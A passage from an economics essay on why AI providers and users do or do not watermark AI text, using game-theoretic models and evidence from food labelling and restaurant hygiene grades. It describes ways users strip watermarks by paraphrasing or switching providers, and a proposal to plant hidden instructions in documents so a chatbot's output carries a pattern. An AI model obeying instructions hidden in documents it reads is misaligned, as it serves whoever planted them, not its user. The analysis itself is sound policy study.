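| 40% | 37.5% | $77.50 | $37.50 |
| 90% | 9% | $94.55 | $54.55 |

This reverses the unraveling in the apple market, where each seller who discloses lowers the price of apples sold without disclosure and so pushes the next seller to disclose. Each user who accepts a mark raises the price of unmarked text, which gives other users more reason to avoid a mark. Human writers also benefit, because the editor suspects them less.

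Marking doesn't have to collapse as a result, because avoiding a mark takes effort. Suppose that every provider marks by default, and that the cost of avoiding the mark is spread evenly among AI users from $0 to $100. About 42% of them will then avoid it. At that point an unmarked article earns about $42 more than a marked one, and evading would cost the remaining users more than that. If the cost doubled for everyone, the share would fall to about 24%. It would not quite halve, because unmarked AI text would be rarer and the gain from evading would rise to about $48. The dollar figures are invented, but with other figures too, making evasion harder would reduce it, and the higher reward for evading would undo part of the reduction.

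Some experimental evidence suggests that people trust unlabelled items more when others carry labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews studies in which putting warnings on disputed content made items without warnings seem more credible. This "implied truth effect" persisted even after the researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. The paper also describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles, and most readers now face a similar mixture.

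Readers can also infer too much from the presence or absence of a label. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an experiment in which labels on AI images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more doubtful of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. Participants treated a label about an image's origin as evidence about whether the accompanying claim was true. A propagandist could therefore gain from using an unlabelled image, whether or not it came from AI.

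Not every study finds such a spillover. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites work on nutrition-style labels for news in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. The size of the effect probably depends on how many labels people see and what they think the labels mean. The probability calculation shows how a careful reader should respond, but many readers won't respond at all.

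### How demanding readers could restore the incentive

A publisher or employer could require every writer to submit either marked AI work or a verified record of human work, rather than accept unmarked text on trust. The record could be a signed history of drafts from the writing software. Human writers would then disclose too, which would change the calculation a great deal.

Suppose again that 40% of AI texts carry a mark, but that 90% of human texts now come with a verified record. Among 100 texts, only 5 human ones lack any evidence of origin, compared with 30 AI ones. A text with no evidence therefore has a 30/35, or about 86%, chance of being AI, up from 37.5%. Most of this increase comes from human writers verifying their texts. If 90% of AI texts carried a mark as well, the chance would be only 50%, because so few unmarked AI texts would remain.

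Whether human writers would voluntarily keep a verified record depends partly on how much AI text is marked. At the prices above, a record raises the value of an article by $22.50 when 40% of AI texts are marked, but by only $5.45 when 90% are. If keeping the record costs $10, human writers will start to do it when 40% are marked. Each one who does so makes the remaining unverified articles look worse, and this unraveling continues until an article without a record sells for $40.

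In the second case, no human writer has a reason to be the first to keep records. But if all the others already kept them, an article without a record would sell for $40, so keeping one would be worth the $10. An editor who refuses unverified work could move the market from no writers keeping records to all of them doing so. Once all human writers supplied records, an AI user would gain nothing by avoiding a watermark, so a provider would have little to fear from adding one.

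The record would have to be hard to fake, but someone could fake it by generating an article and slowly retyping it. An employer that supplies its staff's writing software has an advantage because it can see who opened the AI tool. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, similarly found that in financial markets, the more likely investors are to know whether a company has received information, the worse the news has to be before the company withholds it.

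An editor could also ask writers to declare their use of AI and punish those who lie. In Grossman's paper, a seller who can't prove quality directly can instead offer a warranty tied to something the buyer can observe, such as a car breaking down. A writer could likewise promise to return the fee and pay a fine if a detector finds a watermark in an article sold as human-written. With a 40% chance of detection, a writer who lies about an AI article keeps the $100 fee six times out of ten and pays the fine the other four. The fine must exceed $50 before the writer does better by declaring the AI and taking $40. With a 90% chance, losing the fee is enough to deter lying, even without a fine.

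But a dishonest writer can choose an AI model that doesn't mark its text, and then the chance of detection is close to zero, whatever the average chance is. A warranty works for cars because the seller can't easily stop a bad car from breaking down. A warranty on text would catch careless writers, but it would catch careful ones only if nearly every good model had a watermark that was hard to remove.

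Wu and colleagues model when a platform such as YouTube would require creators to declare AI content. In their model, viewers value declared AI content less. The platform detects some of the creators who conceal it, and those creators face a penalty and lose viewers' trust. The rule benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and saves creators a moderate amount of money. As AI improves, the platform's best policy moves from strict deterrence to catching only some offenders, and finally to dropping the rule.

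The platform takes a share of creators' revenue, so it loses money when a label discourages people from watching good AI videos. Such a platform may stop requiring disclosure just as AI content becomes hard to distinguish from human work. A school earns no commission and has a stronger reason to keep asking who did the work, but it usually doesn't choose or pay for the AI its students use at home.

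## A worked model of two competing providers

Competition can discourage marking even among providers that have no objection to it. *Watermarking is a No-Go*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, argued that a company that watermarks alone puts itself at a disadvantage, even if society would be better off. A small illustrative model shows when this is true and what could change it. Its numbers are made up, except for one from OpenAI's survey.

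### The payoffs

Two providers, A and B, have 50 users each, and each user is worth 1 to their provider. A share s of each provider's users are marking-sensitive. The model sets s at 0.3, roughly the share of respondents in OpenAI's survey who expected to use ChatGPT less, so each provider has 15 sensitive users.

If only A watermarks its output, its 15 sensitive users move to B. If both providers do, sensitive users have no unmarked rival to move to. A fifth of them, 3 from each provider, leave for outside tools, such as a model that runs on their own computer, and the rest stay.

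Marking also brings a provider a benefit b, net of running costs. This could come from a better reputation, lower legal risk, or institutional customers such as schools. It could also come from cleaner training data, since companies that develop their own models risk the decline in quality that *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) calls model collapse.

Each cell of the table gives A's payoff and then B's.

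| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | 47 + b, 47 + b | 35 + b, 65 |
| **A does not mark** | 65, 35 + b | 50, 50 |

If B does not mark, A earns 35 + b by marking and 50 by not marking, so it marks only if b is above 15. If B marks, A earns 47 + b by marking and 65 by not marking, so it marks only if b is above 18. The second threshold is higher because an unmarked provider also wins its marked rival's sensitive users. Both providers prefer both marking to neither marking if 47 + b is more than 50, which requires b to be above 3.

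These thresholds give four possible outcomes:

- **b below 3:** neither provider marks, and both would earn less if both did.
- **b from 3 to 15:** neither marks, although both would earn more if both did.
- **b from 15 to 18:** exactly one marks. The model doesn't determine which, and each would rather be the one that doesn't.
- **b above 18:** both mark without any outside pressure.

When b is between 3 and 15, the providers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. With b = 10, each provider would earn 57 if both marked. But A earns more without marks whatever B does, making 65 instead of 57 if B marks and 50 instead of 45 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice, so neither marks and both earn 50.

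The threshold of 3 holds only if any agreement treats the two providers alike. If only one marks, together they earn 100 + b, because every sensitive user stays with one or the other. A company that owned both services would mark only one of them unless b were above 6. A provider can do much the same by making the mark optional. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* describes the text watermark that OpenAI deployed in 2026 as either EU-only or opt-in. An optional mark does little for readers, since the people with most to hide won't choose it.

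### When an industry pact can help

With b = 10, the providers lose money because each decides alone, which is a coordination failure. A pact to mark would earn each of them 7 more, so they would need no pressure from outside the industry to agree to one.

The pact would still need to deter cheating. If B stopped marking, it would earn 65 instead of 57, and A would fall to 45. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and A would respond to cheating by ending the pact for good. Cheating would then gain B 8 in the first year and lose it 7 in every later year. B would keep marking if it valued next year's profit at more than 8/15, or about 53%, of this year's. With b = 4, the threshold rises to 93%, so the pact is fragile when its members gain little from it.

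B can't cheat in secret, because it attracts sensitive users only if they hear that its text is unmarked, and then A will hear too. A weak watermark is harder to police than a missing one. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders can't inspect a deployed watermark's strength setting, or how predictable text must be before the provider switches the watermark off.

With b = 1, each provider would earn 48 instead of 50 if both marked, so together they would lose 4. Suppose readers would gain 10 and users would lose 2. Marking would then bring society a net gain of 4, but the providers would never agree to it, because the readers who gain aren't part of the pact. This is the externality, and only outside pressure can correct it, such as a law or platforms that refuse unmarked content.

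Both problems can occur together. With b = 10, a pact would also benefit readers, but the providers would choose how strong the mark is and who could use the detector. With b = 16, one provider already marks its output and the other earns 65, so the other would refuse a pact that gave it 63 unless its rival paid it to join.

Economists don't seem to have published a formal model of rival providers deciding whether to watermark. *AI and Human Creativity on Content Creation* (Wu, Hu and Chen, 2025) treats watermarking as a given policy and finds that it can keep skilled human creators in the market when human work is moderately costly. In *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026), a central planner chooses the strength of the watermark.

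In the closest model, from *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms each choose when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. The paper compares their choices under competition with those that would maximise their joint profit and those that would be best for society. Competition can lead to a harmful early release even when the firms' joint interest matches society's, because the first to release wins a larger share of the market.

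The proposed remedy first uses liability rules to align the firms' joint interest with the public's, then reduces the first-mover advantage so that each firm has less incentive to act against that joint interest. For watermarks, an equivalent of the liability rules would address the externality, and anything that made it harder to win a rival's users by not marking would address the coordination failure.

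### Adding a penalty

Suppose a law now requires marks. A provider that doesn't mark faces an expected penalty F, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For example, a 20% chance of a fine of 50 gives F = 10. The penalty lowers only the payoff from not marking, so at least one provider marks once b is above 15 − F, and both do once b is above 18 − F. With F = 10, those thresholds fall to 5 and 8.

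If the penalty is large enough to make both providers mark, the law's effect on their profits depends on b. With b = 10, each earns 57 instead of 50, so both have a commercial reason to welcome the law. With b = 1, each earns 48, so both have a reason to lobby against it.

A modest fine may not be enough. Suppose the law caps the fine at 3% of revenue, the 1 that each user is worth is all revenue, and every offender pays in full. A provider that didn't mark its output would pay 1.5 if its rival didn't either and 1.95 if its rival did. The thresholds would fall only to 13.5 and about 16. A regulator would have much more influence if it could shut providers that don't mark their output out of the market.

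The chance of having to pay a penalty depends on whether anyone can tell a working watermark from a token one. *Watermarking Without Standards* reports a small test of Google's published text watermark and Meta's AudioSeal, a watermark for sound. The detectors found the mark in 9 of 10 unedited outputs but in only 1 of 20 outputs edited by paraphrasing, summarising, adding noise or changing the speed. Two of Meta's image and video watermarks survived similar edits in 19 of 20 cases. If a law requires a "robust" mark without defining the word, a provider could use a fragile one and claim to comply. The paper therefore proposes common benchmarks and independent tests to support the penalties. It compares this to the American system for cryptographic products, where accredited private laboratories test the products and a government agency validates the results.

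A penalty also works badly if it reaches only one provider. With b = 1 and F = 15, a provider covered by the law will mark even if its foreign rival doesn't, but it will lose all 15 of its sensitive users, and only 35 of the 100 users will produce marked output. If the law covered both providers, each would lose only 3 users, and 94 would produce marked output. The Batch predicted that providers in other countries would ignore a national mandate. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* likewise predicts that companies outside the EU's jurisdiction will keep offering unmarked text.

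### What if few users leave?

Without a penalty, the three thresholds are 0.2, 1 and 1.2 times the number of sensitive users each provider has, which is 15 here. If s is 0.02, each provider has only one sensitive user, and every threshold falls to a fifteenth of its former size.

| Outcome | s = 0.3 | s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither marks, and both prefer it that way | b below 3 | b below 0.2 |
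| Neither marks, but both would gain if both did | 3 to 15 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Exactly one marks | 15 to 18 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Both mark | b above 18 | b above 1.2 |

A provider with b = 2, a benefit worth 4% of its revenue, wouldn't mark at s = 0.3 but would at s = 0.02. At that lower value, a fine of 3% of revenue would be enough to make both providers mark, even if marking brought them no benefit. The case for a mandate therefore depends heavily on how many users leave, which surveys measure badly. Anthropic has said it saw no notable drop in usage after announcing Claude's watermark, according to MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*, although the business press reported some cancellations.

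A provider could find out by trying, but it might prefer to let its rival go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find the same in their model, where firms sometimes hold back to learn from a competitor's release whether the technology is safe.

Suppose b = 2, the payoffs are monthly, and neither provider knows whether s is 0.3 or 0.02. If A marks for a month and s turns out to be 0.3, A loses 13 and B gains 15. If s turns out to be 0.02, both can mark from then on and earn 51.8 a month. B learns s from A's trial without risking a loss of 13, so each provider has a reason to wait for the other to mark first.

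### Better models, switching costs and outside tools

The model assumes that sensitive users lose nothing by moving to an unmarked rival. In practice the rival's AI may be worse, or users may have built their work around the one they already use. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci expect switching to become harder as AI agents learn their users' habits and preferences.

Suppose the sensitive users' dislike of marks is spread evenly between $0 and $20 a month. Moving to the other provider costs them the equivalent of $12 a month, and using an outside tool costs $16. Only 6 of the 15 will move to an unmarked rival, and 3 will still leave for outside tools if both providers mark. The thresholds become 3, 6 and 9, so the range in which a pact is needed shrinks from 3–15 to 3–6. If one provider has a much better model, marking is worthwhile for it at a lower b than for its rival.

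Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the opposite effect on a pact. If they were good enough to attract 80% of the sensitive users when both providers marked, each provider would earn 38 + b under a pact. The pact would then be worthwhile only if b were above 12. If all the sensitive users left, a pact would not help at any value of b.

The incentive to stay unmarked also grows with the number of competitors. With five providers of 20 users each, every provider has 6 sensitive users. If four of them mark, the fifth can stay unmarked, attract the other 24 sensitive users and more than double its business. A monopolist would lose only 6 of its 100 users by marking. The Batch made the same point about a monopoly but didn't recommend one as a solution.

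### Detectors that need no mark

An unmarked service is less attractive to someone hiding their use of AI if readers can recognise AI text without a watermark. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell style-based detectors, which work without the provider's help and now perform far better than the classifier OpenAI withdrew in 2023.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors, Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero, on passages of about 500 words. Of 297 passages that Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote from a short, plain prompt, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two. Of 495 human-written passages, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 as AI-written, while Pangram and GPTZero flagged none.

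The detectors did worse when the models imitated an author's style from five samples. Pangram then missed 10% of passages overall and 25% of the scientific ones. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram's error rates stayed close to zero even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text from "humanizer" tools, which reword AI text to disguise it. Pangram was also the only detector they tested that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

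A student who hands in plain chatbot prose therefore gains almost nothing by moving to an unmarked provider if the teacher uses Pangram. A student who has the model imitate their own style has about a 10% chance of evading Pangram. If a watermark detector independently caught 60% of the essays that Pangram missed, that chance would fall to 4%, so moving to an unmarked provider would raise it by six percentage points. If half of the sensitive users decided that this gain was too small to justify moving, s would fall to 0.15 and the thresholds would halve to 1.5, 7.5 and 9.

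Goedecke argues in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* that watermarks will catch nobody new, since any reader suspicious enough to use Anthropic's detector could already have used Pangram. That is probably true of most careless users, but the claim is too strong for scientific writing. Epoch AI also took its human passages from well-known writers, so its results are weak evidence about students writing in a second language, whom earlier style-based detectors flagged too often.

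These detectors also avoid the externality, because the reader who wants the information can pay for it. Axios reports that Substack, a newsletter platform, has built Pangram's detector into its service. In principle, a style-based detector can recognise text from open-weight models and foreign services, which a pact or law may not reach. But a school that already has a good detector gains less from a marked model, so the detector reduces both the benefit b and the number of users who would leave. If the detectors remain this accurate, unmarked text will do readers less harm, which weakens the case for a mandate.

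### Three proposals for changing the incentives

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders' Incentives for Practical Adoption*, want to find uses of watermarks that already suit the people who must adopt them. For example, a provider could use a private watermark to keep its own output out of its training data, which they argue carries no competitive risk because users are unlikely to know about the watermark. But readers couldn't use it to identify AI text, so it wouldn't reduce the externality.

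A private watermark also leaves other companies' output in a provider's training data. Suppose the providers shared their detectors, and each gained an extra amount c whenever the other marked. A provider would receive c whether or not it marked its own text, so the thresholds of 15 and 18 would stay the same, but a pact would be worthwhile once b exceeded 3 − c. Shared detection would therefore make a pact more valuable without giving either provider more reason to mark alone.

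Liu and colleagues also suggest letting readers place the watermark. A conference organiser, for example, could hide an instruction in each paper it sends to reviewers. If a reviewer pasted the paper into a chatbot, the instruction would make the chatbot write its review with a detectable pattern. The provider wouldn't have to mark anyone else's text, so it would have little reason to fear losing customers. The method worked in early tests on leading models, but it can be used only when the reader supplies the document. Attackers also hide instructions in documents, so providers have good reason to train their models to ignore such instructions.

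*Watermarking Without Standards* also starts from companies' fear of losing users, but concludes that they won't keep up costly marking unless the law requires it. It adds that a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark that nobody can verify. In the model, suppose the announcement alone provides 8 of a benefit of 10. If sensitive users realise the watermark is too weak to expose them, none will leave, and each provider will earn 58 with a weak watermark, compared with 57 with an effective one.

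Liu and colleagues don't oppose regulation, but they think it will be slow and that users will escape it through unregulated countries and local models. The disagreement is partly about how many sensitive users would leave if every major provider marked its output, which neither paper measures. If only a fifth leave, a mandate will reach most of the people it is aimed at, but if four-fifths leave, it will mainly mark the output of people who didn't mind.

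Susser and colleagues propose using watermarks to measure how much AI text a platform carries, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease in a town. Even a weak detector can do this well. Suppose a preprint server's operators test 10,000 abstracts with a detector that catches 39% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the detector flags 860 abstracts, the operators can estimate that about 2,000 are marked, give or take 150, without knowing which ones.

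If detectors served only this purpose, users would have little reason to avoid marked models, and s would fall. But the same detector can check a single abstract, so users would have to trust that the server was not doing so. A total would also be useless to a teacher who wants to know about one essay. If many authors had already moved to unmarked models, the estimate would miss the people trying hardest to hide their use of AI.

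## Nutrition labels: what competition revealed and what the law added

Food labelling is the best-measured test of whether sellers disclose voluntarily. Several governments have made food sellers publish facts they could once withhold, and shop records show what people bought before and after. If unraveling had worked completely, shoppers would have learned nothing from compulsory labels that they hadn't already guessed.

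### Salad dressing before and after compulsory labels

The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 requires a nutrition label on most packaged food. Before it took effect, each maker decided whether to print one. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared supermarket scanner data on salad dressings from before and after the change. Under the voluntary system, every low-fat dressing had a label and most of the higher-fat ones did not. As the theory predicts, sellers with favourable information disclosed it without a law.

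But the process stopped partway. Mathios found that the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat, so a shopper who saw no label could infer that a dressing wasn't low in fat, but not how fatty it was. In theory, the makers of the leanest unlabelled dressings should have chosen to label them. Once the law required every dressing to carry a label, the fattiest ones lost a significant share of their sales. Mathios concluded that a mandate can change what people buy even where sellers have a cheap and credible way to disclose.

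The fall in sales of the fattiest dressings could have happened whether or not shoppers had been gullible. Suppose three unlabelled dressings contain 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving. If shoppers guess correctly on average, they will treat each as a 14-gram dressing, so labels will hurt sales of the fattiest and help sales of the leanest. If shoppers naively assume 8 grams, labels will hurt sales of all three.

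It is also unclear why the makers in the middle did not disclose their fat content. Taste may be part of the reason. People who buy blue cheese dressing often want it rich, and a maker whose customers disagree about fat has less to gain from printing the number, as with the curry in de Meza's restaurant example.

### Health claims on cereal

In the mid-1980s, US policy began to let food makers link diet to disease in their advertising and on their labels, and makers of high-fibre cereals started to do so in 1984. In a study for the Federal Trade Commission, Ippolito and Mathios found that the claims significantly changed what people ate and reached groups that government information had missed. People ate more fibre cereal, and manufacturers developed new kinds.

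Ippolito and Mathios, using data on individual diets, reported in a 1990 article that government and general sources of health information had made little difference to cereal choices in the years before the advertising. People responded fastest to the news about fibre if they could get information easily, could process it easily or cared more about their health. Advertising narrowed the differences between consumers by making the information easier to get, but it did not narrow educated people's advantage in making sense of it.

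Companies will spend heavily to spread a fact that helps them sell, and may do it better than a health ministry. But when claims are voluntary, sellers present them in whatever form suits them. In 1990 the US health secretary complained that shoppers needed to be linguists, scientists and mind readers to understand grocery labels. A law can set a standard format, whether or not it also makes labelling mandatory.

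### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County introduced a standard format for restaurant hygiene grades before all its cities required restaurants to display them. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years without requiring them to show diners the results. From January 1998 its inspectors issued a card after each inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Each city in the county decided whether to make display mandatory, and it remained voluntary in cities that had not yet done so.

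Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), used this variation to compare voluntary and compulsory posting at 13,544 restaurants. They combined the inspection records with confidential tax data on revenue, and with hospital admissions for digestive illnesses that nearly always come from food. Their estimates of the change that the cards caused were:

| | Voluntary posting | Compulsory posting |
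|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +3.9% | +5.3% |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +3.3% | +5.7% |
| Hospital admissions for food-related illness (disputed) | −13% | −20% |

Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. When restaurants had to post their grades, an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, while a B raised revenue by about 0.7% and a C lowered it by 1%.

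Restaurants' inspection scores improved almost as much where posting the card was voluntary as where it was compulsory, which gives some support to voluntary disclosure. Jin and Leslie warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because by the end of 1998, 80% of the restaurants were in cities that had made posting compulsory, and owners elsewhere may have been preparing for the same rule.

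Where posting was voluntary, however, restaurants with a B or a C did about as well in revenue as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that news coverage had led diners to think every restaurant had to post its card, so they assumed a restaurant without one hadn't been inspected yet. A B-grade restaurant could therefore hide among the uninspected ones, as sellers with bad news do in Dye's theory. Similarly, a reader who has heard that AI companies must mark their text could wrongly assume that a person wrote an unmarked essay.

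The scores probably also overstate how much hygiene improved. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The fall in hospital admissions is therefore important evidence that kitchens really became cleaner.

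### The dispute over illness

The illness result was influential. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly 30 jurisdictions that adopted restaurant grades after the result appeared. They also found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the policy debates they identified.

A re-analysis reproduced the finding from the original five years of data, then extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state, peaking around 1994. Its main source appeared to be a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling across the region when Los Angeles issued its first restaurant grade card. In 1998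 the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that food-related illnesses and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of the south, the effect disappeared.

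Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, accepted that results from the corrected model were more trustworthy. But they noted that illness in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene throughout southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the supposed effect appeared there at full strength in the first quarter of 1998, before most Los Angeles restaurants had a card.

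The egg ranch is a much better explanation for the illness result. Without that result, it is hard to tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than lenient inspectors. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the evidence that diners respond to a posted grade still stands. A regulator of AI marks could have the same problem if it counted the providers that say they have a watermark without checking whether readers can detect it.

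### Calorie counts at Starbucks

In 2008 New York City began to require restaurant chains with at least 15 outlets nationwide to print calories on their menus as prominently as prices. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) compares every sale at 222 Starbucks shops in the city over 14 months with sales at 94 shops in Boston and Philadelphia, where the menus did not change. The data cover more than 100 million transactions.

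The average purchase fell from 247 calories to 232, or 6%. Customers drank much the same as before, but calories from food fell by 14%, mostly because people bought fewer items. The reduction lasted for the rest of the period studied. Regular customers who had averaged more than 250 calories a visit cut their calories by 26%. Bollinger and colleagues could not tell whether people made up the difference at home, or whether customers of other chains reacted the same way.

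Where calorie information appeared mattered at least as much as whether it was available. Opponents of the law argued that it added nothing because Starbucks already published its calorie counts in brochures and online. But Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of fast-food restaurants that offered the information only in brochures or on posters, where 0.1% of customers looked at it. Subway had posted calories voluntarily before the law, and in a 2007 survey 32% of its customers reported seeing the information, compared with 4% at chains that used brochures or posters. A text watermark that only approved organisations can check is even less accessible to ordinary readers than a brochure is to customers.

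The New York State Restaurant Association had fought the law in court, but Starbucks' revenue did not change significantly. At shops within 100 metres of a Dunkin' Donuts, it rose by 3%, perhaps because the calorie counts led some Dunkin' customers to switch. Bollinger and colleagues stress that the rule they studied covered every chain, and that a chain that posted calories on its own would have had different results. The same distinction appears in the model of two AI providers. The evidence covers only one company, and its main product is coffee, which has almost no calories unless the customer adds something, so a burger chain might have fared worse.

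### Chile's warning labels

Customers in New York could respond only to the food on sale, but a longer-lasting mandate can also change the food itself. Since June 2016, Chile has required warnings on the front of packaged foods that exceed set limits. For breakfast cereals, the relevant initial limits were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams, and about 60% of cereals received at least one warning.

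Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, followed the cereal purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers from 2015 to 2018. They collected nutrition tables for 94 cereals from before and after the law. To learn what people believed about the cereals when none carried warning labels, they surveyed 1,500 people in neighbouring Argentina.

Shoppers switched mainly when a label surprised them. Demand for labelled cereals that people had wrongly believed to be low in sugar and calories fell by 40% relative to unlabelled ones, and it stayed down. Demand for cereals that people already knew were sugary fell only slightly and temporarily.

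Manufacturers responded by changing their recipes, often to bring a cereal just below the limit. Sugar concentration fell by 11.5% and calorie concentration by 2.8%. Prices of unlabelled cereals rose by 5.5% relative to labelled ones, partly because healthier recipes cost more to make.

Shoppers and manufacturers both reacted to the law, so Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to separate the two responses. If manufacturers had done nothing, switching by shoppers would have cut the sugar that people got from cereal by 6.8% and given shoppers a benefit worth 1.1% of their cereal spending. If manufacturers had changed only their prices, the benefit would have been 7% smaller. With new recipes as well, it was 70% larger than from switching alone, or about 1.8% of spending, so manufacturers' responses account for roughly two-fifths of the total benefit. These figures depend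 on the model, including its estimates of how much shoppers value health, whereas the recipe changes can be seen directly on the packets.

The model also suggests that a limit lower than the most informative one would be better. It would give shoppers less information, but it would also give manufacturers a stronger reason to change their recipes and would cut sugar by an additional 38%.

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the work to other kinds of food. Chilean consumers cut their sugar intake by 9% and their calorie intake by 6%. Manufacturers of some foods moved their products below the limits much more often than others did, apparently because some recipes are cheaper to change. In *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, economists writing for the US Department of Agriculture, predicted that mandatory labels might at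 first affect what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose. The Chilean results fit that prediction.

### Buyers of food and readers of AI text

In all these cases, the label informs the buyer. A shopper who dislikes fat can buy another dressing, and a diner who sees a C grade can eat elsewhere, so a seller with a good product gains by revealing its quality. A watermark on AI text mainly informs people who don't pay the provider. The low-fat dressings and the fibre advertisements are therefore the best evidence that sellers disclose voluntarily, but they give little reason to expect that providers will watermark text. The higher-fat dressings are a closer parallel, because most of their makers didn't disclose the fat content until the law required it.

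Golan and colleagues add that mandatory food labels usually work better for filling gaps in buyers' knowledge than for correcting externalities such as pollution. A shopper may read that a farm pollutes a river and still buy its cheese, because the pollution harms someone else. Marks on AI output partly avoid this problem because they inform the person who would be harmed, such as a magazine editor, who can refuse an article after finding a watermark in it.

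A writer who expects marked text to be refused will try to remove the mark, whereas shoppers have little reason to remove a warning from food they bought for themselves. Regulators of food labels can therefore focus mainly on manufacturers, but regulators of AI marks must also account for the millions of users who handle the text after it leaves the provider.

Chile's experience also suggests that users will try hardest to avoid watermarks when readers would learn most from them, because those users have the most to lose. The labels reduced demand most for cereals that people had wrongly thought healthy. Similarly, a teacher who believes that a student wrote an essay would learn much more from a watermark than an airline customer who probably already assumes that the help desk's reply is automated.

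### How an AI user could escape the label

A cereal maker can avoid the warning by taking out sugar, as the Chilean government wanted. Similarly, an AI user can let the model do less. A student could ask a chatbot to criticise an outline and then write the essay themselves, or use it only to proofread, which often leaves too little of a watermark to detect. If the teacher wants students to practise writing, this is an improvement even if no one is caught.

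Users can also avoid a watermark more easily than food manufacturers can avoid a warning label. Chile's limits apply to the sugar in a food, so a manufacturer can't get below them without changing the food. A watermark is a pattern in the model's output, and paraphrasing can remove much of it even though the text is still machine-generated.

Suppose a copywriter would lose $40 on an article if the client found a watermark. Writing the article without AI would take an extra $60 worth of time, and writing most of it, with the model only tidying up, would take an extra $25 worth. Running the AI draft through a paraphrasing tool that doesn't watermark its output costs $1, so the copywriter will do that. If the tool did watermark its output, or the client used a style-based detector that reliably caught reworded text, paraphrasing would no longer help, and writing most of the article would be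 the cheapest way to avoid the loss. A marking law will change how people work only if it makes hiding the AI's role more expensive than reducing it.

Unlike cutting the sugar in cereal, which usually helps, cutting AI use is also not always an improvement. An engineer who writes poor English may give up a good machine translation to avoid a mark, leaving readers with a worse manual. Nobody benefits if a propagandist types out a false story by hand instead. Reformulation benefits readers only when they object to the AI's involvement itself, as they often do in schools.

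A law that exempted lightly edited text would create a threshold, like Chile's sugar limit or the 90-point cutoff in Los Angeles, and users would have a reason to stay just within the exemption or claim that they had. Officials can check a cereal maker's claim in a laboratory, but they have no comparable test for how much of a finished article came from a model, so they would have to rely on the writer's word or a record of drafts.

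## GMO labels: an attribute sellers prefer not to mention

A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a plant, animal or microbe whose DNA scientists have altered by genetic engineering. Most GMO food comes from soybeans and maize. A GMO label resembles an AI mark more closely than a fat or sugar label does, because it discloses a production method that many buyers dislike.

Buyers also can't recognise GMO food by looking at it, tasting it or even eating it for years, as Albert explains in *New technologies and food labelling*. Economists call such an attribute a credence quality. Readers often can't recognise AI text either.

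People also disagree about whether it matters that a food contains GMO ingredients. Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues (2021), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure*, cite a survey in which 49% of American adults thought GMO ingredients made food less healthy, and a scientific consensus that no sound evidence supports this belief. Similarly, an editor may turn down an AI-written article that reads as well as a human one.

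But the person who reads a GMO label also pays for the food, as with nutrition labels. A company that declares GMO ingredients is therefore more like a freelance writer who admits using AI than like an AI provider.

### Voluntary labels in the United States

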